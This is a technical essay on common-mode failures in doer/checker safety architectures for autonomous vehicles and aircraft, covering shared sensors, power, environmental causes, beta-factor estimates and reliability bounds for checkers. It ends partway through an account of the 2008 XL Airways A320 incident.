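# Common-mode failures that remain after an autonomous system's doer and checker are separated: shared sensors, shared power and environmental causes

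## What separating a doer from a checker proves, and what it leaves open

A doer/checker architecture splits an autonomous system into two parts. The doer chooses and issues actions. The checker, a simpler component, tests those actions and can block them. After a veto, a fallback takes over, such as a small controller that stops the vehicle. Designers use this arrangement because the doer is now often a machine-learning system whose behaviour nobody can fully verify. The safety case (the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use) then usually includes the claim that nobody will be harmed unless both the doer and the checker fail.

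That claim holds only to the extent that the two failures are independent. A doer and a checker can run different programs on different processors and still depend on the same sensor, draw on the same battery or operate in the same fog. When one such cause makes both fail in the same way, engineers call it a common-mode failure. This is hard to catch because the outputs of the two components may still agree when both are wrong.

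### One action, from sensor to brakes

An imaginary driverless delivery car is doing 40 km/h down a street at dusk, and a pallet is lying in its lane some way ahead. The car's parts resemble published designs. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) describe a car with a learned perception system, a simpler rule-based backup, monitors that can switch between the two or trigger an emergency stop, and a remote control centre with a human operator. They tested the monitors on a real vehicle.

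The delivery car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, returns a cloud of points, a few of them from the pallet. The doer combines these points with camera images, misclassifies the pallet as new tarmac, and proposes to continue at 40 km/h. The checker has no model of tarmac, traffic or the delivery route. It groups the lidar points into solid lumps and calculates whether the car could still stop before the nearest lump in its path. Continuing would leave no spare stopping distance, so the checker vetoes the proposal. The veto disconnects the doer from the actuators (brakes, steering and motor) and connects the fallback, which brakes the car to a standstill. A remote operator then views the car's camera and lidar streams and decides what to do next.

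Software then compares the deceleration that the fallback commanded with the deceleration that the wheel-speed sensors report. This is a divergence measurement, which compares what the system predicted or commanded with what its sensors then measure. The software raises an alarm if the gap is large and otherwise records it as evidence that the car braked as commanded.

A checker must veto an unsafe action while the fallback can still succeed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but cannot brake in time. A checker that tests only whether something bad has already happened would intervene too late, so the checker needs a correct model of what the fallback can do from the present state.

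### Why the pattern exists and where it came from

Separation is attractive because the checker has much less to get right than the doer. It only has to recognise when driving on would be dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying such a component does not become harder as the doer grows more complex, and that developers need not repeat the work each time they change the doer. This saves a lot of work when the doer is a learned model retrained every few weeks. They also caution that the mechanism should raise confidence in the whole system but does not remove the need for some confidence in the doer.

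*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how narrow a verifiable guarantee can be. The checker in Perception Simplex, an earlier design by the same group, applies a classical geometric algorithm to lidar data. Its guarantee covers any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, and the required height increases with distance. From this guarantee, the designers derive a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. The checker establishes that an obstacle exists but not what it is, and its only response is a full stop.

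Bansal and colleagues credit the underlying idea to Lui Sha, one of their co-authors, whose Simplex architecture paired an unverifiable high-performance controller with a simple backup that could be verified. Embedded-systems engineers call a closely related design the monitor/actuator pair. In *SafeDSE*, Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki (2026) take the name "doer/checker" from Koopman. Koopman and Wagner explained how a monitor built to a high integrity level lets a less rigorously built channel carry out a safety-critical function.

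Aviation had a version of the doer/checker split by 1996, when that year's edition of ARP 4754, the industry's recommended practice for aircraft development, included it as "active-monitor parallel design" (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, 2023). In a typical use, the monitor has to meet level A, the most demanding of five assurance levels, while the complex function only has to meet a lower one, such as level C. The later term "run-time assurance" covers the same family of designs. Hobbs and colleagues describe one example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which went into F-16 fighters in 2014. The human pilot is the doer, and when the system calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

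A simple checker may not be enough when the doer is a learned function. Fenn and colleagues note that simple range checks may not reveal whether such a function's output is safe in context. Designers can add more monitoring, but each addition makes the checker more complex and harder to verify, which is the same problem the doer had.

### Common cause, common mode and fault containment

A fault containment region is a part of a system that may fail as a whole but should not spread its faults to other parts. In the hardware that Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki model, several processor cores sit on one card and share its power and clock, so the whole card is one region. Two programs running on different cores of that card are therefore in the same region.

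ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the car industry's functional-safety standard ISO 26262, defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more elements directly caused by a single event or root cause. A common-mode failure is a common-cause failure in which the elements fail in the same way. The standard gives the example of a system that compares readings from two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If one cause shifts both readings by about the same amount, the difference stays under 5 °C and the system keeps using two wrong temperatures.

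The delivery car can suffer either kind. If a dip in the supply voltage freezes the doer on its last command and makes the checker restart, the failures have a common cause but different modes, and a watchdog timer might well detect that the checker has stopped responding. If a film of dirt on the lidar hides the pallet, the doer and the checker both find a clear road. The car keeps going because both are still responding and there is no disagreement between them to detect.

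Other bodies define these terms differently. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, agrees with ISO about the single cause in its entry *common cause failures* (2015), but its entry *common mode failures* (2024) requires only that different items fail in the same mode, and says the causes can differ. Two lidars that both miss the pallet, one because of a cracked lens and the other because of a loose cable, have suffered common-mode failures by that definition but not by ISO's. An older Electropedia entry, *common mode failure* (2014), which cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, does require a single event or cause. Garcia's *Nuclear Energy Agency's Consensus Position on the Common Cause Failure* requires one too, and counts common-mode failure as one kind of common-cause failure. *Technical Note*, an article in the journal *Nuclear Safety*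 on how to define common-cause failures, concluded that no standard definition existed and that the term meant different things to different people. The ISO usage suits doers and checkers best because it covers both the shared cause, which an engineer can look for and perhaps remove, and the agreement that makes the failure hard to see.

### The safety argument, premise by premise

Written out, the usual argument for a doer/checker system has four premises:

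1. The doer sometimes proposes an unsafe action.
2. The checker detects the unsafe proposal and vetoes it in time.
3. After the veto, the fallback brings the system to a safe state.
4. The doer, the checker and the fallback do not fail together.

If all four hold, harm requires separate failures to coincide, and the safety case can rely on the product of several modest probabilities, which is very small.

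Premise 1 is a concession that makes the architecture practical, since nobody has to show that the doer is always right. Verifying the checker's program supports premise 2. The relevant number is the checker's coverage, the share of the doer's unsafe actions that it catches. Premise 3 needs evidence about brakes, roads and traffic. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, observe that simply stopping can be dangerous in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel, so they want the fallback to be capable of several manoeuvres, including pulling over.

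Separate software and separate processors support premise 2 and part of premise 4. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki specify which part. Their design tool assigns each component to a processor, then generates a safety argument in which every lowest-level claim either cites a completed check or is shown as unsupported. The table follows their account.

| Separation | What it supports | What it leaves open |
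|---|---|---|
| Different program, same core | The checker's algorithm can catch the doer's design errors | A hardware fault in the core can stop both |
| Different core, same card | A random fault in the doer's core leaves the checker running | The card's power and clock, shared inputs, the link between the two, the point of comparison |
| Different card | A fault confined to one card leaves the other running | Shared inputs, the link between the two, the point of comparison |
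| Different type of core | Compilers and machine code differ | Whether the designs are independent |

Between 49 and 62% of the lowest-level claims in the arguments that the tool generated cited a check. Choosing which processor runs each program could not show whether the remaining claims were true.

Even the software row is weaker than it looks. Knight and Leveson showed experimentally that independently developed versions of a program fail in correlated ways, and *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) applies this result to software written by AI agents. A checker with a different and simpler task than the doer's may be less prone to correlated failures than a second copy of the doer would be, but a safety case would still need evidence of this.

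Premise 4 needs its own evidence because the other three do not imply it. A test team might find that the checker catches 99 out of every 100 bad proposals, all of them on dry days with a clean lidar. If most of the doer's bad proposals in service come when spray covers the lidar, the 99% figure does not show how many of them the checker will catch. The argument needs evidence of the checker's coverage in the conditions that make the doer fail, which testing each component separately does not provide. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, similarly requires that the failure of one element not substantially raise the probability that another fails when needed. Redundancy alone does not establish that a system meets this requirement.

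The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells aircraft designers to assume that any single element may fail on any flight, however improbable the failure, and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) counts a group of failures as a single failure unless the designer can show that they are independent. Under this rule, the delivery car's designer would have to treat a doer and a checker with no evidence of independence as one element, and assume that it fails.

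### Where premise 4 can fail in the delivery car

Sensing comes first in the chain, and the doer and the checker both use the lidar. Sharing inputs is normal for this pattern. In the simplest form that Fenn and colleagues describe, the monitor judges the complex function's output from the same inputs. The fallback may have the same weakness. The rule-based backup that Aslam and colleagues built also works from lidar points, and their remote operator sees the vehicle's own lidar and camera streams. The nuclear industry has long had this concern, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety issue *Item C-13* came to include the use of the same sensors for both control and protection.

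Bansal and colleagues prove a related result for software. If the checker takes its input from a module that also feeds the doer's obstacle detector, both can miss a fault in that module, and the original guarantee no longer holds. A shared lidar feeds both in the same way. Their evaluation excludes this case by assuming that every sensor works correctly, and they expect other methods to handle sensor failures. That assumption is reasonable for isolating what they wanted to study, but a safety case that relies on their guarantee has to justify the assumption separately.

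Power is easier to overlook because it does not appear on a data-flow diagram. Even if the delivery car's two processors sit on separate cards, each its own fault containment region, both cards may draw current from one battery through one converter. The brake controller that the fallback depends on may do the same. Törngren and colleagues assign power, steering and braking to a vehicle platform shared by the doer's and checker's channels, and they assume that its makers can make most of it fault-tolerant. For power, premise 4 therefore depends on the platform's design, which the people who wrote the doer and the checker may never have examined.

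Environmental conditions can make the doer and checker fail together even when no part is broken. Freezing rain scatters the lidar's pulses, blurs the camera image and lengthens the car's stopping distance. Both the doer and the checker become more likely to miss the pallet, and if the checker does veto, it may do so too late because it calculated its margin for a dry road. Garcia lists environmental stress on all redundant channels among the causes of common-cause failure in nuclear plants. Results from mild conditions provide little evidence about such failures. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, simulated driving only in daylight, in clear weather and on good roads.

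The measurement used to detect divergence can fail along with everything else. Suppose the fallback brakes on ice, and the brake controller adjusts the brake pressure until the wheels slow at the commanded rate. The tyres slip, so the car slows much less than its wheels do and slides on towards the pallet. The wheel-speed sensors still register the commanded deceleration, so the comparison shows no gap and the record shows a successful stop. If the developers use such records to argue that the fallback works, premise 3 rests on readings that did not match the car's motion when the fallback failed.

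## How a shared cause changes the failure probability

A safety case that multiplies the doer's failure probability by the checker's gets the right answer only if the two failures are independent. The general formula needs one more term. Take a demand, meaning one occasion on which the car has to respond to a hazard such as the pallet. On a demand drawn at random, let A be the event that the doer proposes an unsafe action, and B the event that the checker would let an unsafe action through. Let X equal 1 if A occurs and 0 if it does not, and let Y do the same for B. The product XY equals 1 only when both fail, so its average is the probability that both fail. The covariance of X and Y is the average of XY minus the product of their separate averages, and rearranging that definition gives:

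P(both fail) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(X, Y)

If the doer and the checker each fail once in 1,000 demands and the covariance is zero, both fail on one demand in a million (10⁻⁶). If they always fail on the same demands, both fail on one in 1,000. The covariance can also be negative, when the checker is strongest where the doer is weakest, and the probability that both fail is then lower than the product of their individual failure probabilities.

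*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) explains why engineers should expect the covariance to be positive. Some demands are harder than others for any design, so when one channel fails, the demand is more likely to be a hard one, and the other channel is more likely to fail too. A second channel may still help a great deal, but the covariance for a particular system is very difficult to estimate.

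Dividing the formula by P(A) relates it to the checker's coverage:

1 − coverage = P(B) + Cov(X, Y) / P(A)

Coverage therefore depends on the doer as well as on the checker.

### The beta-factor model

Since engineers rarely know the covariance, they usually replace it with a single number. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that also take out its redundant partner. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, call this the best-known and most widely used model of common-cause failure. It splits a total failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ. The same split works for failures per demand. If each component fails with probability p, then to a close approximation:

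P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p at one in 1,000 and β at 5%, the shared part is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ and the independent part is 0.09 × 10⁻⁵. The total is about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about one demand in 20,000, which is 51 times what it would be if all failures were independent. Coverage drops from 99.9% to about 94.9%.

The next table shows what happens when the designers improve one thing at a time.

| Case | Shared part | Independent part | Both fail |
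|---|---|---|---|
| No shared cause | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| β = 5% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.09 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Same shared cause, checker's own failures cut tenfold | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Same shared cause, checker has no failures of its own | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 5.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Original checker, β halved to 2.5% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.60 × 10⁻⁵ |

Once a shared cause dominates, improving the checker's program barely reduces the chance of harm. Here, making the checker's own failures ten times rarer lowers the total failure probability by less than 2%, while halving the shared part nearly halves the total.

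Careless use of β can hide this. The improved checker in the third row fails on 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ of demands in all, and the shared cause now accounts for about a third of those failures. An analyst who keeps β at 5% for this lower total will calculate a shared-cause failure probability of 0.7 × 10⁻⁵, about seven times too small. The model suits two identical units, but a doer and a checker usually have different failure probabilities, so one shared cause makes up a different fraction of each one's failures.

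The fallback adds a third component. Govardhan Rao and colleagues mention the α-factor model, which estimates the fraction of failure events that disable two units, three units and so on. It lets an analyst distinguish a cause that disables only the doer and the checker from one that also disables the fallback.

### Where values of beta come from

The usual source for β is IEC 61508-6, part of the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronics. In the 2010 edition, an analyst answers 37 questions about eight kinds of defence, which range from physical separation and diversity to staff training and environmental testing. For example, the analyst must say whether the channels' signal cables run separately and whether the sensors use different physical principles. Each answer earns points, partly depending on whether diagnostic tests would reveal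 a failure, and a higher total gives a lower β. For a pair in which either unit can do the job, β can be 0.5, 1, 2 or 5% for logic units, and 1, 2, 5 or 10% for sensors and actuators. The analyst works out one β for the dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect and another for those they miss, multiplies each by the matching failure rate and adds the results.

These numbers are less exact than they look. Govardhan Rao and colleagues point out that the standard does not explain the basis for the points. Their own proposal adds 33 questions and borrows a scheme that caps β according to the company's safety culture, at 10% if it is strong, 20% if moderate and 30% if poor. Those caps also come from judgement and experience. With β at 30%, the worked example gives 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, six times the result at 5%.

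The standard's scope is a bigger obstacle for autonomous systems, because IEC (2010) describes the method as one for hardware-related common-cause failures. Its environmental questions concern whether equipment can withstand conditions such as heat, vibration and corrosion. When spray hides the pallet from a working lidar, no hardware has failed, and separate cables and cabinets would have made no difference. According to IEC (2026), the third edition will add ways to estimate β for redundant devices on one circuit board and for complex semiconductors. These should help designers who put the doer and the checker on the same board or chip, but they still concern hardware. Voting on the draft closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

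### Four driving architectures compared

Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues included common-cause failures in their models of complete driving systems (*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). They compared four designs for a car that drives itself on motorways without human supervision (Level 4 automation). Three of the designs have a doer, a checker and a fallback.

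| Architecture | How it works | Result with the baseline values |
|---|---|---|
| Triple modular redundancy | Three complete driving channels submit commands to two voters | Longest time in service if correct channels rarely disagree, lowest safety if they often do |
| Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback | One monitor checks both the doer and the fallback, and any single failure triggers an emergency action | Second-highest safety, short time in service |
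| Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback | The doer and the fallback each have their own checker | Highest safety over the first 35,000 hours, but more unsafe endings in the long run than the channel-wise design |
| AD-EYE | A supervisor sets limits within which the doer may drive, and nothing checks the fallback's logic | Middling safety over 35,000 hours, highest share of safe endings in the long run |

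In every model, the car is working, safely stopped or in an unsafe state. Complex components, including the doers, checkers and fallbacks, fail at a total rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Simple components, including the voters and the selectors that pass on the chosen command, fail at 10⁻⁶ per hour. In the baseline, 12.5% of a complex component's failures come from shared causes and the rest are independent. A complex component gives wrong outputs in 30% of its failures and no output in the rest. If the system can no longer choose a command, the car performs a stored stopping manoeuvre, which succeeds 85% of the time.

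Drago and colleagues took all of these values from preliminary estimates and from guidelines agreed with an industry working group, not from measurements. They gave every architecture the same failure rates because they had no reliable data to justify different ones. They present their results as comparisons between designs and did not validate them against real vehicles. The constant rates also leave out changes in driving conditions, although *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) shows that safety can vary with operating conditions.

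The researchers then raised the independent share from 80% (the value in their parameter list, though one passage gives 85%) to 95%. As the share rose, the mean time to failure fell in all four architectures. This seems backwards, since independence is supposed to help a redundant system.

A shared cause groups failures into fewer events. Suppose a car has three complex components, each with a total failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a shared cause takes out all three at once. If 80% of each component's failures are independent, failure events occur at a rate of 3 × 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.2 × 10⁻⁵ = 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the first comes after about 38,500 hours on average. At 95%, the rate is 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and the average is about 34,500 hours. A car that stops at the first failure therefore stops sooner, on average, when more of its failures are independent.

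*Reliability of Redundant M-Out-Of-N Architectures With Dependent Components* (Julitz, Tordeux and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations that show the same pattern. Dependence between components shortened the life of a system that needed only one of its three components and lengthened the life of a system that needed all three. Results were mixed for systems that needed two of the three. The channel-wise design stops operating normally when any one complex component fails, so in terms of staying in service it resembles the system that needs all three.

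Mean time to failure is also a poor measure of safety here, because it counts a safe stop and a crash alike as the end of service. The long-run split between safe and unsafe endings is more relevant, and it barely changed with the independent share. This is weak evidence that shared causes do little harm, because the model appears to draw each component's failure mode separately. If so, a shared cause that disables the doer and the checker makes both give wrong outputs only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, and in some of those cases the checker's mistake is to reject a good command. Dirt on a shared lidar, by contrast, would make both miss the pallet nearly every time. The study therefore probably understates common-mode failures, even though it covers common-cause failures.

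### Can simple components share a failure?

Drago and colleagues assume that only complex components suffer common-cause failures and that simple ones are isolated well enough to fail independently. They also assume that a simple component can only fail by falling silent. They acknowledge that real components may behave differently.

An incident that Littlewood and Rushby describe casts doubt on both assumptions. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London ran out of fuel although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks, with the one judged healthier in charge. Both had known faults, and the one in charge could not send its commands to the data bus. An independent unit monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that unit's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and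 Rushby trace the trouble to one mistaken idea about how to judge a computer's health, which had shaped the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning computer.

The rules were simple but wrong, so a proof that each computer followed them would not have exposed the mistake. The computer in charge did fall silent, which is how simple components fail in the model, but nothing else on board treated its silence as a failure.

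The selectors in the driving models could fail together for a similar reason. Each architecture has two identical selectors, so a mistake in their requirements would be in both. If β for the selectors were 5%, the chance of both failing within 5,000 hours would rise from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, or elevenfold.

Even so, the ranking of the architectures would probably stay the same. With the stored manoeuvre failing 15% of the time, shared selector failures would cause about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ unsafe states per hour. In the channel-wise design, silent failures of the monitor alone cause about 10⁻⁶ per hour by the same route. The assumption therefore has little effect on a comparison where complex components fail this often, but a safety case with a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour could not rely on it.

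### Why a coverage figure does not carry over to the next doer

A doer and a checker can become more likely to fail together even if they share no part and nobody changes the checker. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) demonstrated this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions of it, C1 to C5, at successive stages of training. The checker was conventional software that braked when its lidar detected an obstacle. The network did not use this lidar, so a shared sensor could not explain the results.

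The researchers recorded each version driving 2,400 test scenarios without the checker. They then replayed the runs and let the checker brake during the last two seconds before each crash. Coverage was the fraction of crashes the checker prevented. In this test, the checker could prevent crashes but never cause them.

| Traffic | Doer | Crashes per km, doer alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with checker |
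|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | C2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | C5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the checker, but 18% more often with it. Further training had taught the doer to avoid many of the crashes that the checker would have prevented anyway, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were of kinds the checker could not handle. In the coverage formula, Cov(X, Y) / P(A) had gone up.

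A developer who measured coverage with C2 and reused the figure for C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the study's four traffic levels. The simulation gave 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. Their car drove very badly, which gave them enough crashes to count, and a mature system might behave differently. But a safety case cannot assume that the effect is absent. Retraining the doer still does not require developers to verify the checker's program again, but Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the doer and the checker together after every such change.

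### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby showed how to avoid estimating the covariance for systems whose second channel is simple enough that it might contain no faults. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults, and it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler.

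They call a channel "perfect" if it will never fail in a way that violates the critical safety requirements, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If B is perfect, the system is safe whenever A fails. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design and does not change from one demand to the next, so learning that B is imperfect tells us nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. It follows that:

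P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

The probabilities can be multiplied here because p_B is the probability that a fault exists, which does not depend on how often the fault causes a failure. This step is not justified when both channels are merely reliable.

In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and then trust B less too. Littlewood and Rushby account for this by including a probability C that a common fault defeats both channels with certainty. The bound becomes approximately C + P_A × P_B, where C, P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates. If C is 10⁻⁵, P_A is 10⁻³ and P_B is 10⁻², the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵.

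Like the beta-factor formula, this bound is a shared term plus a product, and the shared term soon dominates. If P_A and P_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C. Guidance for British civil nuclear systems recommends claiming a probability no lower than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. Littlewood and Rushby also cite a method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that does not assume independent beliefs. An assessor who can justify 95% confidence that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confidence that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

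For a doer that operates continuously and a checker that monitors it, Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound on the rate of undetected failures:

Undetected failure rate ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B1

F_A is the doer's failure rate, P_B1 is the probability that the checker is imperfect at detecting failures, and M₁ is the rate of failures caused by mechanisms that the doer and checker share, such as a sensor.

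This bound avoids the problem that Terrosi and colleagues found, because a perfect checker catches every unsafe action of every doer. Retraining the doer therefore changes F_A but not P_B1. However, few checkers for driving can benefit from this. The one in the simulation let through about a quarter of the crashes even with the doers that suited it best. Once testers have seen a checker miss a single failure, they know that it is imperfect, so P_B1 is 1 and the bound is no lower than it would be without a checker.

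### What "perfect" means when the inputs are wrong

A proof might show that the delivery car's checker vetoes the doer whenever the lidar data contain a solid lump within stopping distance. If dirt on the lidar removes the pallet from the data, the checker lets the car continue, and the proof still holds. The safety case needs a claim about what is on the road, which a proof about the lidar data does not provide.

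Littlewood and Rushby describe a monitor that caused a failure in flight while following its specification. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were struggling to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor that checked an avionics data bus for faults treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor classified the bus as faulty and triggered a reset, which blanked the displays. Proving the monitor's logic correct would not have prevented this.

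Littlewood and Rushby do not apply the word "perfect" to the match between a monitored property and the real event, because that match depends on sensors and on models of the outside world, and it can be good on one demand and poor on the next. They say it has to be measured as a reliability.

There are therefore two ways to write the delivery car's safety case. One is to count the lidar as part of the checker, which makes the checker certainly imperfect, because a dirty lidar will hide an obstacle on some demands. The other is to claim perfection only for the checker's logic and account for bad inputs separately. If the doer uses the same lidar, failures caused by those inputs belong in M₁. If the checker has its own lidar, the bound still needs a term for the times when bad data from that lidar makes the checker miss a mistake by the doer.

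Littlewood and Rushby expect good design to keep M₁ small, but proving the checker's logic provides no evidence that it is. Suppose the doer fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour and the checker's logic has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, which gives a product of 10⁻⁸ per hour. If 5% of the doer's failures come from inputs that also mislead the checker, M₁ is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is fifty times the product, and further proof about the logic will not reduce it.

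## When the doer and the checker depend on the same sensors

How often a doer and its checker fail together depends heavily on how much of their sensing they share. At one extreme, the checker reads a list of objects produced by the doer's own perception software. At the other, the checker has its own sensors, which share no parts with the doer's and work on different physical principles. Each step towards fully separate sensing removes some shared faults but leaves others.

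### The same object list

Perception software turns raw sensor data into a list of nearby objects with their positions, speeds and types. In the cheapest arrangement, the doer plans from this list and the checker tests the plan against the same list. The checker can then catch planning mistakes. For example, if the list includes a van 15 metres ahead and the doer plans to accelerate, the checker can calculate that the gap is too short and reject the plan.

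Responsibility-Sensitive Safety often works this way. It is a set of formulas from the driving-technology company Mobileye for the distances a car must keep and how it must respond when a gap becomes too small. The formulas come with a proof that a car obeying them will not cause a collision. However, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out the formulas, lists sensing mistakes as something that could still lead to a collision.

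If the object list omits the pallet, the checker can't test the plan against it. The checker can catch some errors from the list alone, such as an object that jumps five metres sideways between two updates. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes a monitor that combines plausibility tests like this with checks against sensor data to find dangerous errors in position and speed. According to the paper, a monitor simpler than the main perception system can detect only some of that system's errors, and checking for missed or imaginary objects requires a redundant sensor source.

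### The same raw data, and Certified Control

The delivery car's checker does better than this because it processes the lidar points itself, which is how it caught the doer's mistake about the pallet. It would also catch a bug in the doer's object tracker. It cannot catch a fault in the lidar itself, such as the film of dirt that hides the pallet from both components.

Processing raw data also makes the checker more complicated. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that a driverless car's checker must be simple enough to verify, must not intervene when the road is clear, and must intervene in time when it is not. They doubt that a checker with its own simplified perception can do all three. For example, snowflakes reflect laser pulses, so a simple rule that brakes when more than a set share of the lidar points are close must either brake for snow or ignore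 a motorcycle that covers few points. Software that can tell snowflakes from motorcycles is much harder to verify. Their argument rests on examples and is not a proof. Bansal and colleagues did build a verified lidar checker, but they tested it only in simulated clear weather, so it does not refute the argument.

Certified Control moves the hard part of this work to the doer. With each proposed action, the doer must submit a "certificate" containing sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. The doer selects the readings but cannot alter them, because each sensor digitally signs its readings. The checker verifies the certificate without interpreting the scene itself.

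In the snow example, the doer removes the lidar points that it classifies as snowflakes and submits the rest, together with the boundaries of the lane and the car's stopping distance. The checker then runs three tests:

- **Distance:** no submitted point is closer than the stopping distance.
- **Spread:** the points extend across the whole width and height of the lane ahead.
- **Density:** the gaps between neighbouring points are smaller than a set limit.

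Each lidar point is evidence that nothing blocks the line between the sensor and whatever reflected the pulse. If the points pass all three tests, no obstacle that is both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. Jackson and colleagues checked this reasoning with an automated solver for up to 100 points, and proved by hand that the checker's code carries out the tests correctly. That code is 32 lines long, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepares the certificate.

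They tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model car. When they dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, the checker still accepted certificates that the path was clear. They then changed the doer to wrongly filter out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. Removing the cables' points left a gap in the evidence, so the density test failed and the checker blocked the action.

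When dirt on a shared lidar blocks laser pulses, the delivery car's checker treats the missing points as empty road, because it looks for solid lumps. A Certified Control checker also shares the lidar with the doer, but it requires points from beyond the stopping distance. If dirt blocks enough of the pulses, the doer cannot assemble a valid certificate and the car stops.

Other sensor faults would still mislead this checker. Jackson and colleagues state that the sensors remain in the "trusted base", the set of parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. A signature shows that a reading came from the lidar and was not changed afterwards, but not that the reading was right. The safety case therefore has to assume that the lidar measures distances accurately and points in the direction the software expects. The readings must also be recent, since a genuine reading of an empty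 road is no longer evidence that the road is clear once a pallet has fallen there. The model car's speed measurements were too inaccurate to rely on, so its designers avoided depending on them by calculating the stopping distance as if the car were always at top speed.

Jackson and colleagues list the checker's dependence on the doer's sensors as a limitation, and suggest giving the checker its own sensor. The doer would give the checker coordinates, and the checker would take its own readings there. The checker would still not need software to interpret the scene.

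### Separate sensors of the same type

If the delivery car's checker has its own lidar, identical to the doer's, it can catch a fault that affects only the doer's unit, such as a loose cable, a failing laser or mud on the window, but not one that affects both units in the same way. Two incidents with Airbus aircraft show how serious such a shared fault can be.

An angle-of-attack sensor is a small vane on the outside of an aircraft that turns with the airflow and measures the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall. Aircraft of the Airbus A320 family have three of these vanes, and their flight-control computers reject a reading that differs too much from the other two. The computers use the accepted readings for a protection function that lowers the nose when the angle approaches the stall, whatever the pilot or autopilot is commanding.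 This function acts as a checker on the pilot or autopilot, which is the doer.

On 27 November 2008, an A320 operated by XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan as flight 888T, a check flight before the aircraft's return to its owner, Air New Zealand. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without following the procedure that protects its angle-of-attack vanes. Water got into two of the three vanes and froze during the flight. Both stuck at nearly the same angle, which was normal for cruising, while the third kept working.

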